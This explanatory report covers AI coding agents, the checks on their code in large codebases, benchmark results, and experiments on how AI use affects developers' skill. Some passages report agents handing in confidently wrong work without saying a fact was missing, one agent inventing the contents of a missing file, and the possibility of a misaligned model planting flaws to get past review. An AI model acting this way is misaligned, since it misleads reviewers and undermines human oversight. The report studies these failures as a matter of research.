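# AI-written software, large codebases and the loss of junior developers' skills

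## How AI-written code is checked and why skill matters

AI-written software is code that an AI model produces from instructions in ordinary language. In the first years of chatbots, developers mostly asked for short snippets and pasted them into their own programs. Now they usually use coding agents, which are AI models that search files, edit code and run commands over many steps to finish a task. Nobody has measured the share of AI-written code across the whole industry, but it is clearly large. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed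 in 2025.

Google's engineers must approve the AI-written code included in its 75% figure. This check is needed because AI models make mistakes, but it works only if the engineers can find them. That may be hard in a large codebase (all the source code of a software system, often millions of lines across many files), where a mistake in one part can cause problems in another. It may also get harder over time, because junior developers now give AI much of the work that taught senior developers to recognise bad code. Some may never learn to judge what AI produces.

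### How a change reaches users

Suppose an online shop sometimes displays a discounted price as $17.995. A developer finds the function (a named, reusable piece of code) that calculates the price and changes it to round to whole cents. That is all the work needed in a small program, but in a large codebase the refund system and the tax reports may also use the function. Other people wrote that code years apart, and it may depend on the unrounded number.

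A developer with a coding agent describes the complaint, and the agent searches for likely files, reads them, edits the function, runs the program and repeats this until the price looks right. The amount of text a model can take into account at once is called its context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A codebase of millions of lines usually exceeds this window, so the agent works from the files its searches found. If the searches missed the refund system, the edit won't account for refunds.

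The tests come next. These are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The team's servers normally run them on every proposed change, along with static analysis, which automatically checks the code for suspicious patterns without running it. Agents also write tests and rerun them until they pass. But a test covers only what its author thought of, so if nobody wrote one for refunding a discounted order, every test can pass even though those refunds are wrong. And an agent that misread the task when it wrote the code may well repeat the misreading in the test.

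The developer or the agent then submits the change as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes with a description. In code review, someone other than the author reads the pull request, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. A good reviewer at the shop would remember that refunds use the price function, a fact that appears nowhere in the pull request. Models now do some of this reading too. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer looks for defects in proposed changes before they can join the codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this reviewer, when run on old changes, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website claude.ai.

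After approval, the team merges the change into the shared codebase and later releases it to users. A defect, a fault that makes software behave wrongly, has "escaped" if it passes every check and reaches this stage. The team can then repair it or revert the change by undoing the merge. Agents also help at this stage. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the affected machines. Claude tested one setting at a time and found that an obscure debugging flag was causing the crashes. Anthropic says this took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

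### Four claims in a chain

An agent can therefore take part in every step, and the worry about skill depends on what work remains for people. Alasdair Allan presented one version of this worry at QCon London, a software conference. *The Ladder is Missing Rungs* (Allan, 2026) describes a "supervision paradox", in which reliance on AI tools disrupts the development of the junior engineers whom companies will later need to oversee those tools. The argument has four parts.

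1. AI models make mistakes in large codebases, and some of the mistakes are hard to see.
2. People have to catch them, because tests and automated reviewers miss too many.
3. Catching them takes skill that people build by writing and debugging code.
4. AI tools take that practice away from junior developers.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. The first hardly matters if models make very few errors, or only obvious ones. The second is false if automated checks become good enough. Compilers are a partial precedent, since programmers long ago stopped reading the machine code they produce. The third is false if people can learn to judge code by reading it and asking a model to explain it. The fourth is false if juniors use AI in ways that still give them the practice.

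The claims also differ in how quickly they can change. A new model can change the first two within months. The last two concern how people learn, which takes years. A developer who starts work in 2026 could become a senior reviewer in the mid-2030s. A company that stops training juniors today is in effect betting that claim 2 will be false by then, and while it may be right, it can't quickly reverse the decision if it is wrong.

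In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) sort coding ability into four kinds and ask how much each matters for overseeing AI. Debugging lets a person detect that generated code is wrong and work out why it fails. Reading code lets a person verify it before anyone deploys it, and understanding the underlying concepts lets them judge whether the code uses a tool as its makers intended. Shen and Tamkin expect the fourth skill, low-level writing, such as remembering the exact form of a command, to matter less as AI tools spread. Losing typing practice is therefore no great loss in itself, but people who write their own code run into errors and have to resolve them, which is how Shen and Tamkin explain why the participants without AI learned more in their trial.

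### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this difficulty in industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, long before AI wrote code. In the paper's account, designers regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they know how to automate and leave him to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. A takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, so it calls for more skill than ordinary running does. But the operator has had hardly any practice, because the machine did the ordinary running.

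Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator who spends long enough only monitoring a plant may come to perform like a beginner. Experienced operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Operators develop the knowledge they need only by using it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

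Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the company asks operators to check a computer it installed because the computer does the job better than they do. In Bainbridge's view, the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

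*AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office work in which AI agents act and a person monitors them. The part about knowledge is the most relevant to programming. A developer who has only approved an agent's changes lacks the experience of breaking the shop's refunds by changing the price function, which would teach them to look for that mistake in future. Clicking "approve" on a long pull request without taking it in is the equivalent of her logbook example. She also wrote that if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even where that is less efficient. For a coding agent, this would mean making small changes in the codebase's usual style.

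Other parts of Bainbridge's argument fit code review badly. Her operators had seconds or minutes to act, and she concluded that people free of time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". A pull request can wait while the reviewer runs the code, looks up its history or asks a colleague. If the change still goes wrong, the team can often revert it, whereas operators can't undo the overheating of a reactor. The monitoring paradox is also weaker for code review, because it applies most strictly to decisions that designers can specify completely, and software tasks are seldom like that. For example, "Round the price to whole cents" doesn't specify what should happen to refunds, and the reviewer may have information about what the shop wants that the model lacks.

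However, a large volume of code can put reviewers under time pressure again. As Anthropic produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. A reviewer with forty pull requests waiting is somewhat closer to Bainbridge's operator than a reviewer who has plenty of time.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and cognitive debt

People who discuss these losses often confuse three conditions that need different remedies. Deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of a skill that a person already had and can try to recover. Bainbridge's rusty expert is the standard example, and a senior developer who has not debugged anything by hand for a year may be another.

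Never-skilling is a novice's failure to acquire a skill because a tool does the work that would have taught it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* traces the term to a 2026 article in the journal *Nature Medicine* about trainee doctors who rely on AI during their formative years. It is not an established finding. The article acknowledges that there is no direct evidence from medical training, and bases its argument on learning theory and early signals in other fields. It also describes a related hazard, mis-skilling, in which the trainee accepts an AI error and remembers it as fact. Someone who never had the skill needs the original training, because refresher practice will not help.

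Cognitive debt is the gap between how well a person or team understands its software and how well it needs to. It is specific to a codebase, so a programmer with twenty years' experience and no loss of ability can build it up in a week by merging changes she has not properly read. Bainbridge noticed something similar in control rooms, where manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An employee quoted anonymously by Anthropic said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A skilled person can close the gap by reading the code, given the time, but someone who never developed the skill will have trouble with the reading itself.

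The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A quiz on programming concepts can detect never-skilling in juniors, but it cannot show whether a team understands its own payment system.

### Counting the defects that escape

A natural way to settle the first half of the worry would be to ask whether AI-written code contains more defects than human-written code. The answer would help, but it would not tell anyone how many faults reach users. For that one needs three quantities:

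E = N × p × (1 − d)

N is the number of changes, p is the share that are defective, and d is the share of defective changes that tests, tools and reviewers catch before release. E is the number of defective changes they miss. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | N | p | d | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| The team makes twice as many changes | 2,000 | 10% | 80% | 40 |
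| Checking also gets worse | 2,000 | 10% | 70% | 60 |
| The defect rate then halves | 2,000 | 5% | 70% | 30 |

In the last row, the code is twice as good as it was at the start, but users still encounter 50% more faults. Failures per change have fallen from 2% to 1.5% while failures per month have risen, so someone could correctly report either progress or decline depending on which they count.

The skill of reviewers affects d. Suppose automated checks catch 60% of defective changes and human reviewers catch half of the rest, for a total of 80%. If the reviewers caught only a quarter of the rest, the total would fall to 70%. The share that gets through would rise from 20% to 30%, which is half again as many defective changes. Automated review can reduce the number that get through. A tool that caught a third of the 60 faults in the third row, the proportion that Anthropic found for its own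 past incidents, would bring them down to 40.

The formula treats p and d as independent, but in practice they are probably linked. If 60 of the 100 defective changes in the first row are blatant and the checks catch them all, while the other 40 are subtle and the checks catch half, the same 20 escape. A better model that made no blatant mistakes but just as many subtle ones would lower the defect rate from 10% to 4%, but d would fall from 80% to 50%, and 20 defects would still escape. The visibility of errors therefore matters as much as their frequency. The formula also gives every defect equal weight, whether it misplaces a button or loses a customer's money.

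N has far more than doubled. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, received roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in output, and they also don't measure the number of changes. But if changes had grown eightfold too, with p steady at 10%, the checks would have to catch 97.5% of defective changes instead of 80% to keep the number that escape at 20.

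### Why this is a safety question

Hospitals, banks and power grids run on software, and a defect that escapes checking there can hurt people who never chose to rely on AI-written code. Checking also matters for AI developers, whose own systems are now largely written by their models. The most recent figure comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on November 2 for its planned stock market listing. Anthropic told investors in the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The average daily volume of code per engineer over the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

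These shares depend on which code is counted. In May, Anthropic attributed over 80% of the lines it merged into production to Claude, and noted that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an earlier outside estimate, put the share of merged lines at about 50% when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already speaking of 90%. Part of the rise from May to September may also come from how the share was measured. Still, the share is clearly rising, and some engineers have stopped writing code altogether. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months.

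The programs that train AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and monitor their behaviour are software too. A defect in a safety test could make a dangerous model look harmless without causing a crash that would alert anyone. Anthropic also warns that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intend, could compound as models build their successors. A misaligned model might even plant a flaw designed to get past review, which would lower d where it matters most.

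According to the filing, Anthropic's internal estimates indicate that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company also says, according to Europa Press, that its data on the pace of development arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after the fact. It does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

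## Tests of models on large codebases

A codebase of 6.5 million lines, at an assumed 10 tokens a line, comes to 65 million tokens. Current models with large context windows, such as DeepSeek-V4, take in about a million tokens at once. Such a model can hold at most 1.5% of the codebase, and less in practice, because its instructions, its reasoning and the output of every command it runs take up the same space. The figure of 10 tokens is rough, but even at half or double that figure, only a small part of the codebase would fit. At 10 tokens a line, a whole program fits only if it has fewer than about 100,000 lines.

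So the agent has to choose what to read, as a human developer does. Nobody keeps 6.5 million lines in mind, and most changes depend on a tiny part of them. The codebase's size does harm only if the agent picks the wrong part or misuses the right one.

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of coding agents, cannot settle whether they can work across a large codebase, because its tasks are small. It consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the codebase, and it solves the task if its change passes the project's tests. Leading models solve more than 75% of the tasks, but *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original fix changed only one file in 86% of them. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 opened just one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%.

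### Where one change can go wrong

Suppose the online shop that displays a price of $17.995 has 6.5 million lines of code. The agent first has to find the function that calculates the price. A search for "price" returns thousands of matches, and the agent can read only some of them.

Several of the matches may look right. One function serves the current checkout, another serves wholesale orders, and a third is left over from an old version of the site and no longer runs, so editing it does nothing. Once the agent has found the right function, it has to trace what other code depends on it. The refund system may use the function through an intermediate file that gives it a different name, and a search for the original name will then miss the refund code.

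The agent also has to follow conventions that nobody wrote down. For example, the shop's developers may always store money as whole cents, because fractions of a dollar cause small rounding errors. An agent that misses this convention can write code that works on every price it tries but is occasionally a cent off on others. Finally, the agent has to make the change everywhere it is needed. If receipts, invoices, refunds and tax reports all need it, updating only three of them leaves a defect.

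Better search tools would help with the first of these problems but not with the conventions, so it matters which one limits agents. Several groups have built tests to find out.

### Finding the code and using it

*ContextBench* (2026) is a test of the search. Experienced developers took 1,136 tasks from 66 codebases in eight programming languages and marked the code that someone would need to read in order to solve each one. To check a marking, they gave a model such as GPT-5 nothing but the marked code and let it attempt the task several times. The benchmark software then logs every line that an agent opens. Recall is the share of the marked lines that the agent opened, and precision is the share of the opened lines that the developers had marked. "Usage drop" measures how much of the retrieved code the agent left out when it came to write its final change. Four models from 2025 had these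 results, with recall, precision and tasks solved measured on a subset of 500 tasks:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Usage drop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 0.18 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 0.20 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 0.43 | 36% |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 0.44 | 40% |

GPT-5 missed about two in five relevant lines, and most of what it read was not on the developers' list. Gemini read less and missed more. The two models with higher recall also solved more tasks, which suggests that search matters. But the usage drop points to a different weakness, since all four models failed to use some of the relevant code they had opened. Elaborate search tools didn't reliably help. With GPT-5 as the model, a simple agent that used ordinary shell commands often retrieved code better than four more complex systems, though three of the four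 solved slightly more tasks.

The low precision makes the agents look worse than they are, because an agent sometimes has to open a file to rule it out, as a person would. The tasks are also harder than average because the developers favoured ones that earlier agents had failed.

Li and colleagues tested how well AI agents choose the right file to fix and trace connections between files. They made the SWE-bench codebases harder to read without changing what the programs do. Where one file used code from another, they routed the connection through a chain of four intermediate files. They renamed the file that needed fixing and put near-copies beside it. They also moved fixed values from the code into separate data files. The agents then had to fix the same bugs. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.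 Claude Sonnet 4.6 held up best, falling from 75.2% to 63.2%, while GPT-4.1's score fell by more than half.

The study also reports a much lower average, 25.3%, across four kinds of task on the altered codebases. Three are new: restoring a missing link in a chain of files, working out which of several similar files really runs, and recovering the names of values. An agent that is bad at these puzzles may still be fairly good at fixing bugs. The fourth is the original task of fixing bugs, limited to those whose fix spans several files. On those bugs, the average fell from 34.8% before the code was altered to 17.9% after. Even in unaltered code, the models solved multi-file bugs only about half as often as bugs in general.

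Old codebases do contain forwarded connections and abandoned near-copies, but seldom all around the one file that needs repair, so this is a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday performance. The agents opened more files in the altered codebases but moved from reading to editing less often, which suggests that they found the relevant code but could not work out how it fit together. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a short description of the alterations and of how the files were related, its success at restoring chains rose from 11% to 82%. The description gave away much of the answer, but the result also shows that GPT-5 could write the code once it understood the structure. The researchers also tried a fairer remedy, which made the agent explore the codebase and write its own summary of the structure before editing anything. This helped all four models they tried it on.

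### Giving the model everything

Models can fail to fix bugs even when they don't have to search for the relevant code. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Each prompt contained every file that the correct fix changes, plus other code from the project to fill it up to 64,000 tokens, and the model had to give the fix in a single reply. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5-nano solved none, though GPT-5-nano had solved 31% when it worked as an agent and read the code in small steps. The agents' successful runs were also short, with DeepSeek R1 using about 8,500 tokens on average when it succeeded and 15,600 when it failed.

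This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Both models in the 64,000-token test are small. Many of their answers failed because the patch had the wrong line numbers or named a file that did not exist, mistakes that an agent with editing tools would discover immediately. The failed agent runs may have been longer because their tasks were harder.

In *ReCUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) ran a similar test with larger models. They emptied the functions in one file of a real codebase, gave the model the rest of that part of the codebase and its documentation, and asked it to rebuild the file. They did this for 366 files, and the material averaged 71,000 tokens, which is well within a large context window. GPT-5, the best of eight models, rebuilt 37.57% of the files well enough to pass every test. More than half of the files had no internal documentation, so the model had to work out what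 the missing code was for from how other files used it. That is hard for a person too, and there is no human score for comparison, but search can't explain the failures because the model was given the surrounding code.

### Missing facts and outdated rules

These experiments change many things at once. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, instead supplied or withheld individual facts. They define the "coherence debt" of an edit as the number of facts it needs that the agent does not have:

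D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

C is the set of facts that the edit must agree with, R is the set of facts in the agent's recent context, and K is the set the model remembers from training. The formula counts the facts in C that are in neither R nor K. For example, the price change might depend on three facts: refunds use the function, tax reports use it, and the shop stores money in whole cents. An agent that has read only the refund code would have a debt of 2, because no model's training data would have covered this shop.

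The first experiments showed that models can update programs using either information in the prompt or memory of a library. The researchers invented four programming libraries and asked models to update programs from one version of a library to the next, with 12 requirements per task. The models met none of the requirements in any of 154 trials without the code or the rules, but met at least 9 of the 12 in 299 of 300 trials with both in the prompt. On an update to Pydantic, a real and popular library, most models passed 53 of 79 tests from memory, without seeing any code. After the researchers renamed the library's parts, models passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials.

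This is a reason to distrust scores on famous open-source projects. A company's private code is more like the renamed library, so an agent working on it has to get from its context what it could have learned in training about a famous project.

Next, the researchers tied groups of files to eight arbitrary secret values, with four tests depending on each value. When they removed none, two, four, six and eight of the values, the agents passed 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0 tests. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that when a fact is missing, agents fail at all the work that depends on it, and only that work. This exact proportion partly results from the design, though, because nobody can deduce a random value and the eight groups did not depend on one another. In a real codebase, one wrong belief about how prices work could spoil many later edits.

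The result on distance was less predictable. A fact was as useful 128,000 characters away from the edit as it was right beside it. In another seven trials, the researchers stated sixteen rules once and then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one after another. The agent was still following every rule after about 140,000 tokens.

The most important finding for code reviewers is that most of the agents did not reliably report when they lacked a fact, so a reviewer may see a change that looks finished, with no sign that part of it is a guess. With all eight values missing, Anthropic's Claude Opus reported in all eight trials that it could not proceed. Among three other Anthropic models, Fable reported the problem in six of eight trials, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, each running in a different agent program, never reported it and confidently handed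 in wrong work every time. Haiku sometimes created the missing file itself and made up the contents. The samples are small, but a separate set of 96 trials with Haiku gave nearly the same rate.

The team also tested coding conventions, including storing money in whole cents, by writing a standards document that contradicted the existing code. Agents followed the document in all 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice and the surrounding code showed the better one. In a further comparison, agents used the better practice 100% of the time with a correct document, 33% of the time when the practice appeared only in the existing code, and never when a document required the worse one. Teams can act on these results with little effort by writing down their conventions and deleting guidelines they no longer follow.

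### Where the explanations conflict

Raju and colleagues blame the length of the context. Mohammadi and colleagues say that what matters is whether a fact is present at all, and they find that its distance from the edit makes no difference. These explanations can't both be complete.

The results disagree partly because the tests were set up differently. At about four characters a token, 128,000 characters are about 32,000 tokens, half the length at which the small models failed. The trials with sixteen rules went far beyond that, but they used more capable models and an easier task. Obeying a stated rule or copying a stated value is easier than working out from a large amount of code why a program fails.

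In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) offer a third explanation. When they tested how well models reason about the behaviour of real programs, the main bottleneck was the number of pieces of information a question required the model to combine. They measured this separately from how much code the model had to read and how long a chain of steps it had to simulate.

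Most of these results fit the idea that agents may be good at using a fact stated outright, wherever it is in the context, but much worse at inferring one from several pieces of code, even when they have all the pieces. That would explain the 33% on conventions that only the code demonstrated, GPT-5's trouble with rebuilding files, and the large gains when Li, Zhang and colleagues described the structure to the agents. It could also explain why ContextBench's agents opened relevant code and then didn't use it. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied the distance, the amount of code and the number of pieces together on one current model. If it is right, larger context windows will help less than people expect, and accurate notes about a codebase will help more.

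Mohammadi and colleagues also looked for their effect in SWE-bench, but whether an agent had recently read the files connected to its edit did not predict whether it solved the task. They suspect that the models had already learned these popular projects in training, or that the connections they could measure between files were not the ones that mattered. Their theory has good support on tasks they built, but none yet on real bug reports.

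### Jobs that touch many files

Shi and colleagues tested whether agents finish every part of larger jobs. Their benchmark consists of 170 refactorings, which are changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. The refactorings come from 70 open-source projects and change 11.5 files on average, not counting tests. The largest moves NASA's F Prime flight software to a new shared file of basic definitions, which affects 244 files. GPT-5.2 did best of six models, completing 41.2% of the refactorings. It completed only 21.8% when run in a simpler agent program, so the scores depend on the agent program as well as the model.

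The models usually failed by stopping too early. In nine tasks out of ten, the original developers had changed up to about 20 files, while the two models examined changed only up to about 10. The models often found and changed the central code but left out configuration files, supporting files for the tests, or some of the places that use that code. The benchmark's tests exposed these omissions. If a company's tests don't cover an omitted file, the company depends on its reviewer to notice the omission, which is hard because a pull request lists only the files that the agent changed.

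*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets still larger jobs. Each of its 115 tasks is a real upgrade of an open-source project from one version to the next, with a median of 3,700 changed lines in 51 files. In one task, an upgrade of the optimisation library Optuna, the two versions were 164 days apart, and the agent has two hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of thirteen models, completing 39.1% of the upgrades. Its average on a second score, which gives credit for finished parts, was 69% across all tasks, so it did roughly half of the work on the upgrades it did not complete. Success fell as the number of files grew. Claude completed 48% of the upgrades with the fewest files and 19% of those with the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 43% to 8%.

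Stronger models also failed in different ways. Xu and colleagues had an AI model sort 3,603 failed parts by cause. For Seed-2.0-Pro, the weakest of the thirteen models, 41% of the failures were code that would not build into a working program, and another 31% lacked the required feature. For Claude Opus 4.6, 58% of the failures were code that built but behaved wrongly. These are shares of each model's own failures, and Opus failed far less often, so it did not necessarily produce more hidden faults in total. Automated tools catch code that doesn't build without anyone needing to see it, but it takes a good test or a skilled reader to find code that builds and behaves wrongly. As models improve, these harder-to-find faults make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

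Agents can also fail at long jobs in small programs. In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents build a web service and then change it over up to 100 rounds, with five changes requested in each. The programs never grew beyond about 6,000 lines, or 60,000 tokens as calculated above. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and left out the leading closed models because of the cost. Without any test results, the best model, GLM-5, completed an average of 6.2 rounds before its first failure. When it received detailed reports of failed tests and two more attempts at each round, it averaged 57. When it was told only that something had failed, it averaged 10.7.

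In many of the failures, agents broke an explicit instruction. For example, they accepted empty values where the instructions forbade them, although the instruction file was still in their working folder. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the agent that followed sixteen rules through 96 tasks. But the models differ, and long StaminaBench sessions compress the earlier conversation to save space, so the agents may have lost some detail. Feedback clearly helped, but the benefit depended on tests that the researchers' software generated from an exact specification, and few teams have anything as complete.

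These scores are already out of date. The best models tested in the three benchmarks came out between late 2025 and spring 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. On the version upgrades, Opus 4.7 scored seven percentage points higher than Opus 4.6, and agents have now successfully rewritten some very large programs. Newer models may still do worse as the number of files grows, since both strong and weak models did in these tests. Even the largest codebases in these benchmarks are much smaller than 6.5 million lines. Those in the version upgrades hold at most about 10 megabytes of source code, or roughly 250,000 lines at 40 characters a line.

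### Code that passes the tests but is not fit to merge

Benchmark scores depend on tests, which can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. Shi and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in nearly 60% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models had failed to solve. In 35.5%, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct solutions, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that narrow tests arise because the original developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every correct solution.

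Other tests let bad work through. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked open-source maintainers whether they would merge changes written by AI into their projects. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, the researchers also had them judge changes written by people and adjusted the result accordingly.

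daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary of the study, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failure at the main task as reasons for rejection. A maintainer can reject poorly written code that works, so not every rejection indicates a defect. The other two reasons are defects that the tests missed and a skilled reader caught.

The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. They had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's objections and try again. For that reason, METR does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. But the result does mean that an agent with a benchmark score of 60% may produce usable changes less than 60% of the time, at least when no person tells it what is wrong.

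### Time saved in familiar codebases

A team might accept some bad changes if the tools saved enough time overall. METR also tested whether AI tools save time, in a randomised trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers working in mature codebases they knew well. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised many people, but it applies to the tools of that time and is not evidence about the agents of late 2026.

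In METR's follow-up, METR (2026), by contrast, developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped up open-source developers by late 2025, and warns that the true gain could be much larger than its estimates.

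The problem with the follow-up is who took part and which tasks they brought. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Developers increasingly declined to join, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 25% of her time overall, but if she keeps the first five tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

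METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much work gets done. Some developers report very large gains, but their estimates are no substitute for measurement, since METR found in its first trial that such estimates can be quite unreliable. METR is now changing the design of its study. The age of the code may also matter, since one company's records show smaller gains from AI in its older repositories.

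## Experiments on learning to program with AI

METR's trials measured how fast developers work with AI, not how much they learn while using it. Learning matters to the claims that people need practice to get good at catching mistakes and that AI tools take this practice away. Several research groups have studied learning by having some people do a programming task with an AI model and others do it without one, then testing everyone without AI.

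### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The best-known of these experiments is the randomised trial that Shen and Tamkin published in January 2026. They recruited 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers, and paid each $150. All of them wrote Python at least once a week and had tried AI assistants, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous code lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. The trial imitated the way developers often have to learn a new library at work, from a short tutorial and a few small exercises.

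After a warm-up without AI, participants had 35 minutes to complete two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant with access to their code, which would write a complete, correct solution on request. The researchers told all participants to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz on debugging, reading code and Trio's concepts, without using AI. The quiz did not include writing code, so that syntax errors would not affect the scores.

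The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points, which is closer to 15% of a 27-point quiz than to the 17% they report, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. They also express it as an effect size:

d = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation = 0.738

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.738 means that the typical participant without AI outscored about 77% of the AI group. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.010). But with 26 people in each group, the gap's true size is uncertain. A rough calculation gives a plausible range for d of 0.2 to 1.3, which is from small to very large.

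The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.391), although everyone in it finished the second task and four people in the other group ran out of time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI did save time, and the gap in quiz scores was larger (d = 1.7). Several people without AI in that pilot had struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main trial. AI may therefore save more time on real tasks, where nobody supplies such hints.

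### Learning from errors

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions, which fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation that people without AI learned by resolving errors. The median number of errors during the tasks was three for participants without AI and one for those with it. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had AI.

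Developers learn more from some errors than from others. A mistyped variable name takes seconds to fix and has nothing to do with Trio. But a developer who calls one of Trio's asynchronous functions without the keyword "await" only prepares a job, which never runs. Python then shows a warning that the job was never awaited, and the developer has to work out the difference between preparing a job and running it. Another error occurs when a developer passes Trio a prepared job where it needs the function itself. The quiz covered these ideas, and people without AI ran into such errors far more often.

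This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The researchers randomized access to AI but not exposure to errors, so some other effect of working without AI, such as reading the instructions more closely, could have produced the gap. Their preregistered analysis plan also did not include the breakdown by type of question. One rival explanation, that typing code helps people remember it, looks weak because people in the AI group who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

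If developers learn by dealing with errors, better models could worsen the loss of skills, because a developer whose assistant is nearly always right rarely has anything to debug.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Averages hide how differently people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
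|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
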